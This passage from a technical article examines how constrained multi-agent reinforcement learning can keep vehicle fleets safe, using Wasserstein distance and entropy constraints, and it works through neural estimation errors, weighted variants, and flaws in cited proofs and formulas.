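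Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz, provided that the functions between the layers are too. Korotin and colleagues suspect that this normalisation makes the network less able to represent the true potential. Another design, which uses orthonormal weight matrices and activations that sort their inputs, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function.

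These methods limit the slope in straight-line distance. Any network that meets this limit also meets the city-block condition, but the limit may exclude the best city-block potential. For example, φ(x, y) = x + y is 1-Lipschitz in city-block distance, but its maximum slope in straight-line distance is about 1.41, which exceeds the limit of 1.

The c-transform avoids the Lipschitz condition by using two functions. The network supplies φ, and the method computes ψ(j) = minimum over i of [distance(i, j) − φ(i)], the largest value for which φ(i) + ψ(j) never exceeds the distance between i and j. The resulting estimate cannot exceed W1 if the minimum is taken over every point of μ. A minimum over only a small batch can miss the true minimum, and then the estimate may be too high.

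### How large the errors are

Mallasto and colleagues compared these estimates with an exact solver on three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). In one test they took two sets of 512 images from each collection and trained a small network for 500 steps. The table gives their results when both training and evaluation used the full sets.

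| Images | Exact W1 | Weight clipping | Gradient penalty | c-transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.65 | 2.03 | 4.21 | 12.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.78 | 4.00 | 11.10 | 24.77 |
| CelebA | 43.07 | 20.93 | 28.17 | 43.06 |

The c-transform was almost exact, while clipping and the gradient penalty gave estimates between 16 and 65 per cent of the true distance. Training on batches of 64 made the gradient penalty much less accurate. Its estimate for MNIST was 1.49, while the c-transform still gave 11.4. Short training explains part of the shortfall, since clipping and the gradient penalty had not fully converged after 15,000 steps in a longer run on CIFAR-10.

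Korotin and colleagues trained for longer and found errors in the other direction. They built pairs of distributions with a known W1 and gave the networks only samples from them. To build each pair, they chose a 1-Lipschitz potential, the minimum of several cones, and moved each sample straight down its slope. The potential drops by exactly the distance each sample travels, so the plan passes the optimality test and the average distance is the true W1.

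| Pair | True W1 | Gradient penalty | W1 × (1 + W1/20) | Spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 1 cone | 58.24 | 212.07 | 227.8 | 178.77 |
| CelebA, 16 cones | 29.78 | 64.38 | 74.1 | 78.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 cone | 29.66 | 66.25 | 73.6 | 20.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 cones | 18.82 | 36.16 | 36.5 | 13.26 |

The fourth column comes from a short calculation, not from the paper, and accounts for most of the gradient penalty's error. Suppose the network learns the true potential but multiplies it by K. The training objective, K × W1 minus a penalty of λ(K − 1)², is then largest at K = 1 + W1/(2λ). Korotin and colleagues used λ = 10, so a fully trained network should give an estimate of W1 × (1 + W1/20). The measured values are close to this, though each comes from a single training run.

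If this explanation is right, the error depends on the units of the map. With a true W1 of 0.3 on a map of length 1, K is 1.015 and the estimate is 1.5 per cent too high. If the same map is 10 km long and measured in kilometres, W1 is 3 and the error is 15 per cent. In metres, W1 is 3,000 and the estimate is about 151 times the true distance. A planner who uses a gradient penalty should therefore rescale the map first or raise λ.

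If a spectrally normalised network is 1-Lipschitz, its estimate should never exceed the true distance, apart from sampling noise. On the faces, the estimate was about three times the true distance, so that network was not 1-Lipschitz, probably because it used convolutions. Normalising a convolution's table of weights does not ensure that the whole operation stretches its input by a factor of at most 1.

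Dividing a network's estimate by its measured slope does not make it accurate either. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) reports a test on a gradient-penalty network where the true W1 was 41.21. After division by the steepest slope found among the test points, the estimate was about ten times too small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that a neural critic may not have found the exact potential.

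All these measurements concern images or artificial distributions, so the percentages may not carry over to fleets. This matters little for vehicles on a two-dimensional map, because the linear programme gives the distance directly. Korotin and colleagues also found that an exact solver applied to samples was precise in low dimensions but badly overestimated W1 in high ones.

### Which errors are dangerous

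For a safety constraint, the direction of an error matters more than its size. In the three-cell example, the population violates the closeness constraint with C = 0.2. A poorly trained network that learned φ(s) = 0.5s gives a distance estimate of 0.15, so the planner accepts the population as safe.

For a separation constraint, the same mistake does not cause a violation, but it reduces the reward somewhat. With the same threshold, the population at distance 0.3 is safe, but the planner rejects it because the network estimates the distance as 0.15.

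Couplings have the opposite effect. The product coupling gives 0.42, so with C = 0.35 the planner rejects a safe population under a closeness constraint and accepts one that is too close to the risky reference under a separation constraint.

| Estimate from | Compared with the true W1 | Closeness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1-Lipschitz function | Equal or lower | Can miss a violation | Errs on the safe side |
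| A valid coupling | Equal or higher | Errs on the safe side | Can miss a violation |
| A network that is only roughly 1-Lipschitz | Either | Can miss a violation | Can miss a violation |

A planner should therefore use a coupling to certify closeness and a 1-Lipschitz function to certify separation. Most neural methods for W1 train a potential, so they suit separation constraints better than closeness constraints, which are more useful. A potential can still prove that a population violates a closeness constraint, because if a 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound above C, the true distance also exceeds C.

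The last row of the table describes networks with a gradient penalty. If such a network learns φ(s) = 1.5s, the estimated distance is 0.45, and under a separation constraint with C = 0.4 the planner accepts a population whose true distance is only 0.3. Dividing the estimate by an upper bound on the network's slope would restore the guarantee, but the steepest slope found at some test points is not enough, because the network may be steeper elsewhere.

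Computing both a lower and an upper bound on W1 shows how far off either could be. The function φ(s) = 0.5s gives a lower bound of 0.15 and the product coupling gives an upper bound of 0.42, so the planner cannot yet tell whether W1 is below 0.2. Improving the function and the coupling brings both bounds to 0.3, so W1 is 0.3.

When the averages come from samples, the planner should also allow for sampling error and evaluate the network on vehicles it was not trained on. On a unit square with city-block distance, a 1-Lipschitz function varies by at most 2, so its average over 10,000 independent vehicles has a standard error of at most 0.01.

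### Steering the policy with the potential

The potential also shows the planner how to reduce a violation. If the population distribution changes slightly, then

change in W1 ≈ Σ φ(i) × change in μ(i)

The potential φ is the derivative of W1 with respect to μ, provided that φ is unique up to an added constant. This is because W1 is the maximum of many expressions that are each linear in μ, and the expression that attains the maximum also gives the slope of W1 for small changes in μ.

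In the three-cell example, moving a share of 0.01 from position 1 to position 0.5 gives the population (0.3, 0.41, 0.29). With φ(s) = s, the formula predicts that this move changes the distance from the reference by 0.01 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.005. The new distance is 0.295, as predicted.

A policy gradient method, which improves a policy by small changes to its parameters, can use the potential φ as a penalty on each state. Under a closeness constraint, the planner gives a vehicle in state s a penalty proportional to φ(s), and the policy learns to move vehicles from states where φ is high to states where it is low. If the planner enforces the constraint with a log barrier, the penalty grows as the slack shrinks. A separation constraint reverses the sign of the penalty. The planner has to update φ as the policy changes, because φ is the derivative of the distance only at the current distribution.

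A network can get the gradient's direction right even if its estimate of W1 is poor. Korotin and colleagues compared the gradients of the trained networks with those of the true potential, with a score of 1 if they pointed in the same direction and 0 if they were at right angles. On the faces, the gradient-penalty networks scored 0.96 and 0.92, although they overestimated W1 by factors of 3.6 and 2.2. The weight-clipping networks scored 0.35 and 0.48. In 128 dimensions, the gradient-penalty score fell from 0.92 on the simplest pair to 0.56 on the most complicated.

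A method can also estimate the distance relatively well but its gradient poorly. On a CIFAR-10 pair with a true W1 of 18.82, one version of the batch c-transform estimated 24.36, much closer than the gradient penalty's 36.16, but its gradient scored only 0.09. A planner may therefore need one method to check the distance and another to steer the policy.

The potential may not be unique at cells that are empty in both distributions. If the population is (0.3, 0.7, 0) and the reference is (0.6, 0.4, 0), setting φ = 0 at position 0 forces φ = 0.5 at position 0.5, but φ at position 1 can be anything from 0 to 1 without affecting the computed distance of 0.15. If a network outputs 0 there, sending vehicles from 0.5 to 1 appears to reduce W1, but moving a share of 0.01 raises it to 0.155. The planner can avoid this error by giving φ the largest value that the Lipschitz condition allows at each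 such cell, which here is 1.

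## Weighting some regions more than others

W1 counts a kilometre of displacement the same everywhere on the map. A planner may care more about some places, such as the streets around a hospital, and want the constraint to react more strongly there. For applications that need "emphasis on certain regions", Jusup and colleagues add a weight function w to the dual formula in the appendix to their 2024 paper:

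W1^w(μ, ν0) = supremum over 1-Lipschitz f of ∫ w(s) f(s) (μ − ν0)(ds)

The supremum is the smallest number that no choice of f exceeds, or infinity if there is no such number. The weight w(s) is zero or positive. A weight of 3 triples the contribution of any difference between μ and ν0 at s, and a weight of 1 everywhere gives back W1. (The appendix weights entropy in a similar way.)

### Why the printed formula is usually infinite

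If f is 1-Lipschitz, so is f + c for any constant c. In the unweighted formula the constant cancels, because μ and ν0 both add up to 1. In the weighted formula it changes the value by

c × (∫ w dμ − ∫ w dν0)

The bracket is the average weight over the population minus the average weight over the reference. Unless this difference is zero, a large enough c of the right sign makes the value arbitrarily large, so the supremum is infinite.

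The following example is not from the paper. Two points lie at positions 0 and 1, with weights w = (1, 3). The population is μ = (0.5, 0.5), the reference is ν0 = (0.8, 0.2), and the unweighted W1 between them is 0.3. The average weight is 2 over the population and 1.4 over the reference, so adding a constant c to f adds 0.6c to the weighted integral. The integral is 0.9 with f = (0, 1) and 600.9 with f = (1000, 1001).

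The pile and the ditch had equal volumes before weighting, but now the pile has 2 units of sand and the ditch holds only 1.4, so no coupling exists. *Imaging with Kantorovich-Rubinstein discrepancy* (Lellmann, Lorenz and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem for signed measures, where the supremum over 1-Lipschitz functions is unbounded if the total mass is not zero.

As a result, both constraints stop working. A population satisfies the closeness constraint only if its average weight exactly equals the reference's, so in the two-point example only ν0 itself does. Moving one vehicle in 100,000 from position 0 to position 1 satisfies the separation constraint at any threshold, even if the fleet started exactly at the risky reference.

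A neural network would return a finite number, which would hide the problem. In the example, each training step with a learning rate of 0.001 raises the constant term of the network's output by 0.0006, which adds 0.00036 to the estimate. After 10,000 steps, this drift alone has added 3.6. A gradient penalty does not stop the drift, because it limits only the slope of the output.

The appendix does not prove that the weighted distance meets the algorithm's smoothness condition. This gap does not affect the paper's simulations, which constrain entropy instead.

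### Rescaling the totals or pinning the function

An obvious fix is to divide the weighted population and the weighted reference by their totals, so that each adds up to 1 again, but this can make the constraint less sensitive to a position as its weight grows. In the example, the two distributions become (0.25, 0.75) and (0.571, 0.429), at distance 0.32. If the weight at position 1 rises from 3 to 100, both distributions have nearly all their mass there, and the distance falls to 0.03.

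Alternatively, the planner can require f to be zero at one chosen point. Mathematicians often pin Lipschitz functions this way, as in *A pre-adjoint approach on weighted composition operators between spaces of Lipschitz functions* (2023). The pinned f never exceeds the distance to the chosen point, so the supremum is finite on a bounded map, but its value depends on which point is chosen. In the example, the distance is 0.9 with f(0) = 0 and 0.3 with f(1) = 0.

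The pinned point acts as a depot that absorbs or supplies the difference between the two totals. The weighted population has 0.9 units too many at position 1 and 0.3 too few at position 0. If the depot is at 0, all 0.9 units must travel there, but if it is at 1, only 0.3 units travel and the other 0.6 stay where they are. The weight at the pinned point has no effect because f is zero there, so a planner who pins f at the hospital cancels the emphasis on the hospital.

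If w is Lipschitz, pinning also satisfies the algorithm's smoothness condition. When the population changes from μ to μ′, the pinned distance changes by at most the largest value of ∫ w f d(μ − μ′), and by duality this is at most the Lipschitz constant of the product w × f times W1(μ, μ′). *Integral representation and supports of functionals on Lipschitz spaces* (2020) gives the product rule for bounded functions:

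Lip(w f) ≤ Lip(f) × max |w| + max |f| × Lip(w)

Here Lip(f) is at most 1 and |f| is at most the diameter of the map, so the safety function has Lipschitz constant at most

max w + diameter × Lip(w)

If the weight rises linearly from 1 to 3 along a road between the two points, the bound is 3 + 1 × 2 = 5. This bound cannot be improved in general, because with f(s) = s the product is s + 2s², whose slope at position 1 is 5. The learning algorithm requires extra slack in proportion to this constant, so weighting some regions more heavily means the planner faces a tighter constraint.

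A weight that jumps at a district boundary gives a much worse bound. On the 25 × 25 map of Shenzhen, a jump from 1 to 3 between neighbouring cells gives w a Lipschitz constant of 2/0.04 = 50, and the bound is 99. If the weight rises over five cells instead, the bound falls to about 22. On a continuous map, the weight must not jump at all.

### Bounding the function

The planner can keep the values of f between −B and B instead of pinning f. In the example, if B is at least 0.5, the best choice is f = (B − 1, B) and the distance is 0.3 + 0.6B, which is 0.9 for B = 1 and 6.3 for B = 10.

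With B = 1 this is the flat metric, also known as the bounded-Lipschitz distance, between the weighted population and the weighted reference. Piccoli and Rossi (2013), in *On properties of the Generalized Wasserstein distance*, prove that it equals the minimum cost of a transport problem in which each unit of mass is either moved, at a cost equal to the distance, or removed, at a cost of 1. Lellmann and colleagues derive a version with separate penalties for moving mass and for leaving it unmatched. In the example, moving 0.3 units from position 1 to position 0 adds 0.3, and removing the remaining 0.6 at a penalty of B per unit adds 0.6B, so the total is 0.3 + 0.6B, as before.

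Problems of this kind belong to unbalanced optimal transport. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Chizat, Peyré and colleagues, 2015) develops a class of distances that combine transporting mass with creating and destroying it. *Computing the Distance between unbalanced Distributions* (Schmidt and Düll, 2023) estimates the flat metric by training a neural network as the test function. Schmidt and Düll took particular care to make distances from separately trained networks comparable, which a planner needs when checking every time step against one threshold.

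Bounding f avoids the choice of a depot and replaces the diameter in the Lipschitz bound with B, which helps on a large map. But the planner now has to choose B, and nothing in the fleet corresponds to it, because no vehicle disappears. The 0.6 units exist only because the formula gives a vehicle weight 1 at position 0 and weight 3 at position 1.

B also caps how much one misplaced unit can add to the distance. Removing a unit in one place and creating it in another adds 2B, so moving it adds less only if the move is shorter than 2B. With B = 1 km and equal weights, a vehicle 3 km from its reference position counts the same as one 9 km away.

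### Changing the ground distance

The repairs so far attach the weight to the vehicles. It can go on the roads instead. Dweik and Górny (2021), in *Optimal transport approach to Sobolev regularity of solutions*, study transport with the distance

d_k(x, y) = minimum over paths from x to y of ∫ k ds

where k is a positive function on the map and ds is a small step along the path. A kilometre through an area with k = 3 counts as three. The planner then computes W1 with d_k in place of the ordinary distance. Both distributions still add up to 1, so couplings exist, constants cancel, and the result is a true W1.

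In the dual formula, the limit on the slope of f at each place s becomes k(s) instead of 1. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) interprets f as the price of a good, which cannot differ between two places by more than the cost of moving the good between them. The price can therefore change more over the same distance where movement is more expensive.

If k rises linearly from 1 to 3 along the road between the two points, the road has a length of 2 and the distance in the example is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The next table shows how each version changes as the weight at position 1 grows. In the last row, k rises linearly from 1 to that weight.

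| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals rescaled to 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| f zero at position 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 30 |
| f zero at position 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| f between −1 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 30 |
| Changed ground distance | 0.30 | 0.60 | 15.15 |

The changed distance is also easier to use with the learning algorithm. No path becomes longer than max k times its ordinary length, so the safety function has Lipschitz constant at most max k, which is 3 here, even if k changes abruptly. On a grid with city-block distance, the earlier linear programme needs only one change: the limit in each of its 1,200 neighbour conditions goes from 0.04 to 0.04 × k.

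To limit how many agents can enter a hazard, the planner has to put the extra length in front of it. In the earlier example, with ν0 uniform on [0, 0.5], the hazard at [0.9, 1] and C = 0.05, the constraint allowed up to 11.65 per cent of the agents in the hazard. Setting k = 3 inside the hazard changes nothing, because in the worst case the agents stop at its edge. Setting k = 3 on the strip from 0.7 to 0.9 lengthens the gap from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the maximum share of agents in the hazard to 6.1 per cent.

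To get down to 1 per cent, k on the strip must be about 24, which is large and also raises the Lipschitz constant to 24. But the rest of the map keeps its tolerance of 0.05, or 500 metres on a 10 km map, whereas the ordinary W1 needed a threshold of 40 metres everywhere. Under a separation constraint, the same change weakens the constraint, because longer distances make the threshold easier to reach.

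### A zero weight ignores a region

Setting w = 0 on a flooded district allows vehicles in, because differences between μ and ν0 there contribute nothing to the integral. A planner might mistakenly expect this setting to keep vehicles out.

In the three-cell example, let the hazard be at position 1 and set w = (1, 1, 0). The reference (0.6, 0.4, 0) has no vehicles in the hazard, and the population (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) has 30 per cent of its vehicles there. If f is fixed at zero at position 0, the weighted distance is zero, so the population satisfies even the strictest closeness constraint. If f can take values between −1 and 1, the distance is 0.3, but only because the population has fewer vehicles than the reference at position 0. If the hazard had several cells, rearranging the vehicles among them would not change the distance.

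In the changed ground distance, travel through a region where k = 0 adds no distance. Vehicles that enter the region from outside still count towards the Wasserstein distance, but the region also becomes a shortcut. If the planner sets k = 0 on a river, directly opposite points on the two banks are at distance zero, even if the nearest bridge is kilometres away. Dweik and Górny rule this out by requiring k to be positive.

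A constraint can sensibly ignore regions where it serves no purpose. Jusup and colleagues (2025) evaluate their accessibility constraint for ride-sourcing only over residential zones, leaving out green areas and rivers. The constraint therefore does not reward covering a river, but it does not forbid vehicles from going there either.

### Capping the share in a region

The direct cap μ(R) ≤ ε does limit the share of vehicles in region R. In the three-cell example, the population violates a 1 per cent cap on position 1, whatever the reference distribution is.

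Caps of this kind are common in work on robot swarms. In an example from *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019), agents move between the cells of a grid and must avoid cells with obstacles, and no cell may ever hold more than 30 per cent of the probability mass. The final distribution has 22.5 per cent in each of four target cells, so the cap matters only during the transition. *Safe Markov Chains for Density Control of ON/OFF Agents with Observed Transitions* (2016) caps the expected share of agents in every bin except the corners, where agents are meant to gather. Three bins exceeded their limits when the caps were not enforced. Enforcing the caps keeps the expected shares within the limits at every step from a safe starting distribution, but the swarm approaches its target more slowly.

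Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also set limits directly on the density of states, partly to avoid designing and tuning a cost function for each requirement.

*It Is Much Safer to Be Sparse than Connected* (2026), a paper on steering robot swarms, limits the integral of the squared density over a restricted area, which caps the share of the population there only indirectly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mass in the area is at most the square root of the product of the area and the limit. If the total mass is 1, the area is 0.04 and the limit is 0.01, the area can hold up to 2 per cent of the population when the agents spread evenly over it, but only 1 per cent when they crowd into a quarter of it. Being stricter on crowded agents makes the constraint suitable for robots that may collide, but a planner who wants a particular maximum share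 has to work out the corresponding limit first.

A planner can also weight each place by how dangerous it is and cap the average weight ∫ w dμ, as with the partial count in a buffer zone. As a function of μ, this average has Lipschitz constant Lip(w). In the two-point example, the reference has an average weight of 1.4 and the population has an average of 2, so a cap of 1.5 allows the reference but not the population.

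Neither kind of cap controls how the fleet is distributed over the rest of the map. A fleet parked entirely at position 0 satisfies both caps but leaves every other district without service. A planner who needs both coverage and protection can combine a cap with an unweighted closeness constraint and set each limit separately.

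## Entropy terms: spreading the population out

A cap needs a region and a closeness constraint needs a reference distribution. An entropy constraint needs only a threshold:

H(μ) ≥ C

An entropy term requires the population to be spread out, regardless of where the dangers are. Jusup and colleagues (2024) propose it to prevent overcrowding, and all their simulations use it.

### Entropy as closeness to the uniform distribution

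On a map with N cells, let u be the uniform distribution, which gives every cell the share 1/N. The KL divergence from μ to u is

KL(μ, u) = Σ μ(i) log(μ(i) × N) = log N − H(μ)

so H(μ) ≥ C means exactly the same as KL(μ, u) ≤ log N − C. The entropy constraint is therefore a closeness constraint that uses KL divergence and a uniform reference. Mixing two populations that satisfy it gives a third that does, because the entropy of a mixture is at least the average of the two entropies.

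Jusup and colleagues set C = p × log N, where p is the entropy fraction. The constraint can be loose even when p is near 1. A population spread evenly over M cells has entropy log M, so it passes if M is at least N^p. On the 625 cells of the Shenzhen map, p = 0.85 requires 238 cells, so the fleet can leave the other 387 empty. Alternatively, it can put 23 per cent of its vehicles in a single cell if the rest are spread evenly over the other 624. The effect of p also depends on the grid. With 50 × 50 cells, p = 0.85 allows 69 per cent of the map to be empty, compared with 62 per cent on the 625-cell grid.

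The 2024 paper defines the constraint with differential entropy, which replaces the sum by an integral and the shares by a density:

H(μ) = −∫ μ(s) log μ(s) ds

The maximum differential entropy is the logarithm of the map's area. On a unit square this maximum is zero, so every uneven population has negative entropy. The paper's condition C ≥ 0 would then allow only the uniform distribution, and a fraction p of the maximum would be zero for any p. The simulations avoid this problem because they use the grid version. A real fleet needs a grid anyway, because its vehicles occupy isolated points, which makes its differential entropy minus infinity.

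### Entropy and W1 compared

On a line of length 1 divided into 100 cells, one fleet is spread evenly over every second cell and another is spread evenly over the left half. Both have entropy log 50, which is 85 per cent of the maximum, so both satisfy an entropy constraint with p = 0.8.

The W1 distance from uniform is 0.005 for the first fleet, because half of its vehicles have to move by one cell, and 0.25 for the second. With C = 0.05, the first fleet satisfies a W1 closeness constraint and the second violates it. A regulator would want this for service coverage, because every customer is at most one cell from a vehicle in the first fleet, while the second leaves half the line without service.

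If the danger is collisions inside a cell, the two fleets are equally crowded, and entropy is right to treat them alike.

A high entropy does imply some closeness in W1. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), and W1 is at most the map's diameter times total variation. So

W1(μ, u) ≤ diameter × √((log N − C)/2)

On the line of 100 cells with p = 0.95, this gives 0.34. That is a weak guarantee, because no population on the line is farther than 0.5 from uniform.

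### When spreading out adds risk

Spreading agents out helps when the danger is too many agents in one place, as with congestion, or too few, as with poor coverage. It can do harm when the place itself is dangerous. Suppose the cell at position 1 on the three-cell map is flooded and the planner sets p = 0.95. Then at least 18.5 per cent of the vehicles must be in that cell, because any lower share would make the population too uneven.

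A population that avoids K of the N cells has entropy at most log(N − K). Jusup and colleagues (2025) classify 154 of Shenzhen's 625 cells as non-operational, including rivers and green spaces. A fleet that avoids all of them can reach at most 95.6 per cent of the maximum entropy, so a p above that forces some vehicles into them. A lower p allows vehicles to stay out of these cells but does not require it, and in the 2024 simulations some vehicles ended up in areas of water.

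Entropy also depends only on the share of agents in each state. The 2025 paper applies its constraint to vehicles that are not repositioning, after rescaling their distribution to add up to 1. A fleet with only 1 per cent of its vehicles available therefore satisfies the constraint if those vehicles are evenly spread, although customers may wait a long time.

### What weights do to entropy

The 2024 paper also applies its weight function w to entropy:

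H^(w,ε)(μ) = −∫ w(s) log(μ(s) + ε) μ(ds)

Here ε is a small positive number that keeps the logarithm finite. What the weights do depends on whether the planner uses densities, as in this formula, or cell shares, as in the simulations. On a unit square with N equal cells, each share is the density divided by N, so (ignoring ε)

weighted entropy from shares = weighted entropy from densities + log N × ∫ w dμ

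If w is 1 everywhere, the last term is the constant log N. With unequal weights, it favours populations in heavily weighted places. With 625 cells, the factor log N is 6.4, which is large enough for the term to dominate.

The next table, which is not from either paper, gives the share of the population in the reweighted cells when the weighted entropy is at its maximum.

| Change to the weights | Uniform population | Maximum with cell shares | Maximum with densities |
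|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 3 on 25 of 625 cells | 4% | 83% | 2% |
| Weight 0 on 154 of 625 cells | 25% | 0% | 72% |

A planner who triples the weight around a hospital could therefore draw most of the fleet there or halve the number of vehicles nearby, depending on a seemingly minor technical choice. If the 25 cells cover a hazard, using a high weight with cell shares pulls agents into it.

The 2024 paper suggests giving water cells zero weight to keep vehicles out of them. With cell shares, this discourages the planner from putting vehicles in the water, because they add nothing to the entropy there, but it does not forbid it. At p = 0.85 of the weighted maximum, up to 17.6 per cent of the fleet can still be in the 154 water cells. With densities, a zero weight can attract vehicles. The function −μ log μ is largest at a density of 1/e ≈ 0.37, so the planner can raise the entropy by moving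 surplus vehicles from the rest of the map into the water.

### A missing factor in the 2025 formula

The preprint of the 2025 paper prints the weighted entropy as

−∫ w(s) log(μ(s) + ε) ds

where μ is now the density of available vehicles. The integral runs over area instead of over the population, so the formula lacks the factor μ(s) that the 2024 version has. Without it, the integral behaves in the opposite way. For equal weights on a unit square and negligible ε, it is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to μ, which is zero when μ is uniform and positive otherwise. A lower bound on it would force vehicles to bunch together.

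The same happens with a sum over three cells. The uniform distribution scores 3.30 and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) scores 3.32. The distribution (0.6, 0.4, 0) scores 24.5 with the paper's ε of 10⁻¹⁰, because one of its cells is empty.

This is probably a misprint that did not affect the simulations. The paper describes entropy as largest for a uniform distribution, and its numbers fit the ordinary formula. For p = 0.05, 0.5 and 0.85, the paper gives the largest possible logarithm of the slack as 1.77, 1.12 and −0.08. With the factor restored, the maximum entropy over the 471 operational cells is log 471, and log((1 − p) × log 471) gives all three numbers. According to EPFL's *Two papers published in TRC* (2026), the paper has since appeared in *Transportation Research Part C*, and that version may print the formula differently.

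### Why smoothed entropy is not Lipschitz

The learning algorithm in the 2024 paper needs a safety function that is Lipschitz in W1. Jusup and colleagues acknowledge that differential entropy is not Lipschitz in general, because the logarithm is unbounded. They propose the ε-smoothed entropy instead, which is the formula above with w = 1:

H^ε(μ) = −∫ log(μ(s) + ε) μ(ds)

Their appendix claims that its Lipschitz constant is 1/ε. Finely rippled populations, which W1 barely distinguishes from the uniform distribution, disprove this. On the interval [0, 1], let the density be

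μ(s) = 1 + cos(2πks)

where k is the number of ripples. Its cumulative distribution differs from the uniform one by sin(2πks)/(2πk). The average of |sin| is 2/π, so the area between the two, which equals W1, is 1/(π²k).

The entropy does not change with k, because extra ripples only rearrange the same density values. Without smoothing, the uniform distribution has entropy 0 and the rippled one has −(1 − log 2), a gap of about 0.307. With smoothing the gap is

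r − log(2r) − log(1 + ε), where r = 1 + ε − √(2ε + ε²)

which also does not depend on k. For ε = 0.1 it is 0.297.

| Ripples k | W1 to uniform | Gap in smoothed entropy | Largest gap allowed by the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.297 | 1.013 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.297 | 0.253 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.297 | 0.010 |

The claim fails from k = 4 onwards. A larger constant cannot fix it, because the gap does not go to zero as W1 does, so smoothed entropy is not continuous in W1.

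To find the error in the printed proof, let μ be the uniform distribution and ν the rippled one. The proof correctly bounds the gap by the sum of two terms:

|∫ log(ν(s) + ε) (ν − μ)(ds)| + |∫ [log(μ(s) + ε) − log(ν(s) + ε)] μ(ds)|

It then bounds the second term by W1/ε, on the grounds that log(x + ε) has slope at most 1/ε. But x here is a density, so the slope is the rate at which the logarithm changes with density. Bounding the term by W1 through duality would require a limit on how fast a function changes with *position*. The slope limit only bounds the second term by 1/ε times the average difference between the densities, which is about 0.64 for every k.

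The proof makes a separate error in the first term. It replaces the logarithm with its maximum and takes that maximum outside the integral, leaving the integral of ν − μ, which is zero. This step is invalid because ν − μ is positive in some places and negative in others. For ε = 0.1, the first term is 0.642 and the second is 0.345, whatever the number of ripples.

### What a fixed grid changes

On a grid, ripples cannot be finer than the cells. Any mass that changes cell has to travel at least one cell width d, so the share that changes cell is at most W1/d. The smoothed entropy on the grid is

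−Σ μ(i) log(N μ(i) + ε)

where N μ(i) is the density in cell i on a unit square. Moving a small share from one cell to another changes this sum by the share times the difference between the slopes of the two cells' terms. That difference is at most log(1 + N/ε) + 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at most

(log(1 + N/ε) + 1)/d

With ε = 0.1, this is about 244 on a 25 × 25 grid, 556 on a 50 × 50 grid and 1,251 on a 100 × 100 grid. The bound is nearly exact, because entropy changes at almost this rate when the whole fleet is in one cell and the first vehicles move to a neighboring cell. The constant grows without limit as the grid gets finer, consistent with the rippled example, whereas a W1 closeness constraint has constant 1 on every grid.

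Without smoothing, entropy has no Lipschitz constant, even on a fixed grid. When a small share x of the population enters an empty cell, that cell's entropy term grows by x log(1/x). The gain per unit of mass is therefore log(1/x), which grows without bound as x shrinks. This affects the 2024 simulations, which use Shannon entropy without smoothing.

For that case, Jusup and colleagues cite a theorem that they describe as showing Shannon entropy to be Lipschitz in a scaled W1. The theorem is from Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Wasserstein continuity of entropy and outer bounds for interference channels*, and it proves something weaker. The distance in it counts every change of cell as 1, however far apart the cells are. For a single location per agent, this is total variation. If the total variation between two distributions is x, their entropies differ by at most

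x log(N − 1) + x log(1/x) + (1 − x) log(1/(1 − x))

With 625 cells, the bound is 0.120 for x = 0.01 and 0.00166 for x = 0.0001. The ratio of the bound to x rises from 12 to about 17, and it keeps rising as x shrinks. Polyanskiy and Wu describe this superlinear dependence as sharp.

The theorem can still help a planner. Since x is at most W1/d, an error of 0.0004 in W1 on the Shenzhen grid changes x by at most 0.01, and extra slack of 0.12 covers it. The 2024 simulations instead assume a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, which would give extra slack of only 0.00004.

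Polyanskiy and Wu prove linear bounds on entropy differences between populations whose positions are noisy. One of their theorems covers agents whose final cell is partly random, with every cell possible. The constant in its bound is the largest logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two final cells. With the movement noise from the Shenzhen simulations, a standard deviation of 0.0175 map widths, the constant is about 3,000. Entropy on that grid never exceeds 6.44, so the bound is useless for nearly all pairs of populations.

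Another theorem applies to differential entropy after Gaussian noise, with a Wasserstein distance based on squared distances. The noise removes fine ripples quickly. On a ring of length 1, noise of this size reduces the entropy gap for 20 ripples from 0.307 to 0.002. Noisy vehicles can therefore produce only populations that are better behaved than the counterexample, but the 2024 proof does not use the noise.

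### A constraint or a bonus in the reward

A planner can also encourage spreading through the reward. In the 2024 paper's swarm benchmark, an older method subtracts log μ(s) from the reward of an agent at s, so that agents lose reward in crowded places. Averaged over the population, −log μ(s) is exactly the entropy H(μ). This crowding penalty is therefore an entropy bonus with coefficient 1. (Many reinforcement-learning methods add a bonus for the entropy of the policy's actions, which makes each agent act more randomly and need not spread the population.)

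An entropy bonus with a fixed weight α does not guarantee a minimum level of entropy. Suppose that vehicles can choose any cell at no cost, that cell i pays r(i), and that the planner maximises the average payment plus α × H(μ). The best share of vehicles in cell i is then proportional to exp(r(i)/α). On the three-cell map with payments of 0, 0 and 1 and α = 0.5, the shares are (0.107, 0.107, 0.787), with entropy 0.67. If the payment in the third cell doubles, they become (0.018, 0.018, 0.965), with entropy 0.18. The weight α has not changed, but the higher payment draws almost all of the fleet into the third cell.

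With the constraint H(μ) ≥ 0.67, the distribution would stay as it was. To get the same result from a bonus, the planner would have to notice the change and double α. Jusup and colleagues favor the constraint because it lets the planner decide in advance how much crowding is acceptable, without adjusting the reward by trial and error. Like a limit on the discounted total, a bonus also lets a well-spread hour compensate for a crowded one.

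The bonus has one practical advantage, which is that it always gives an answer, even when no policy can satisfy the constraint.

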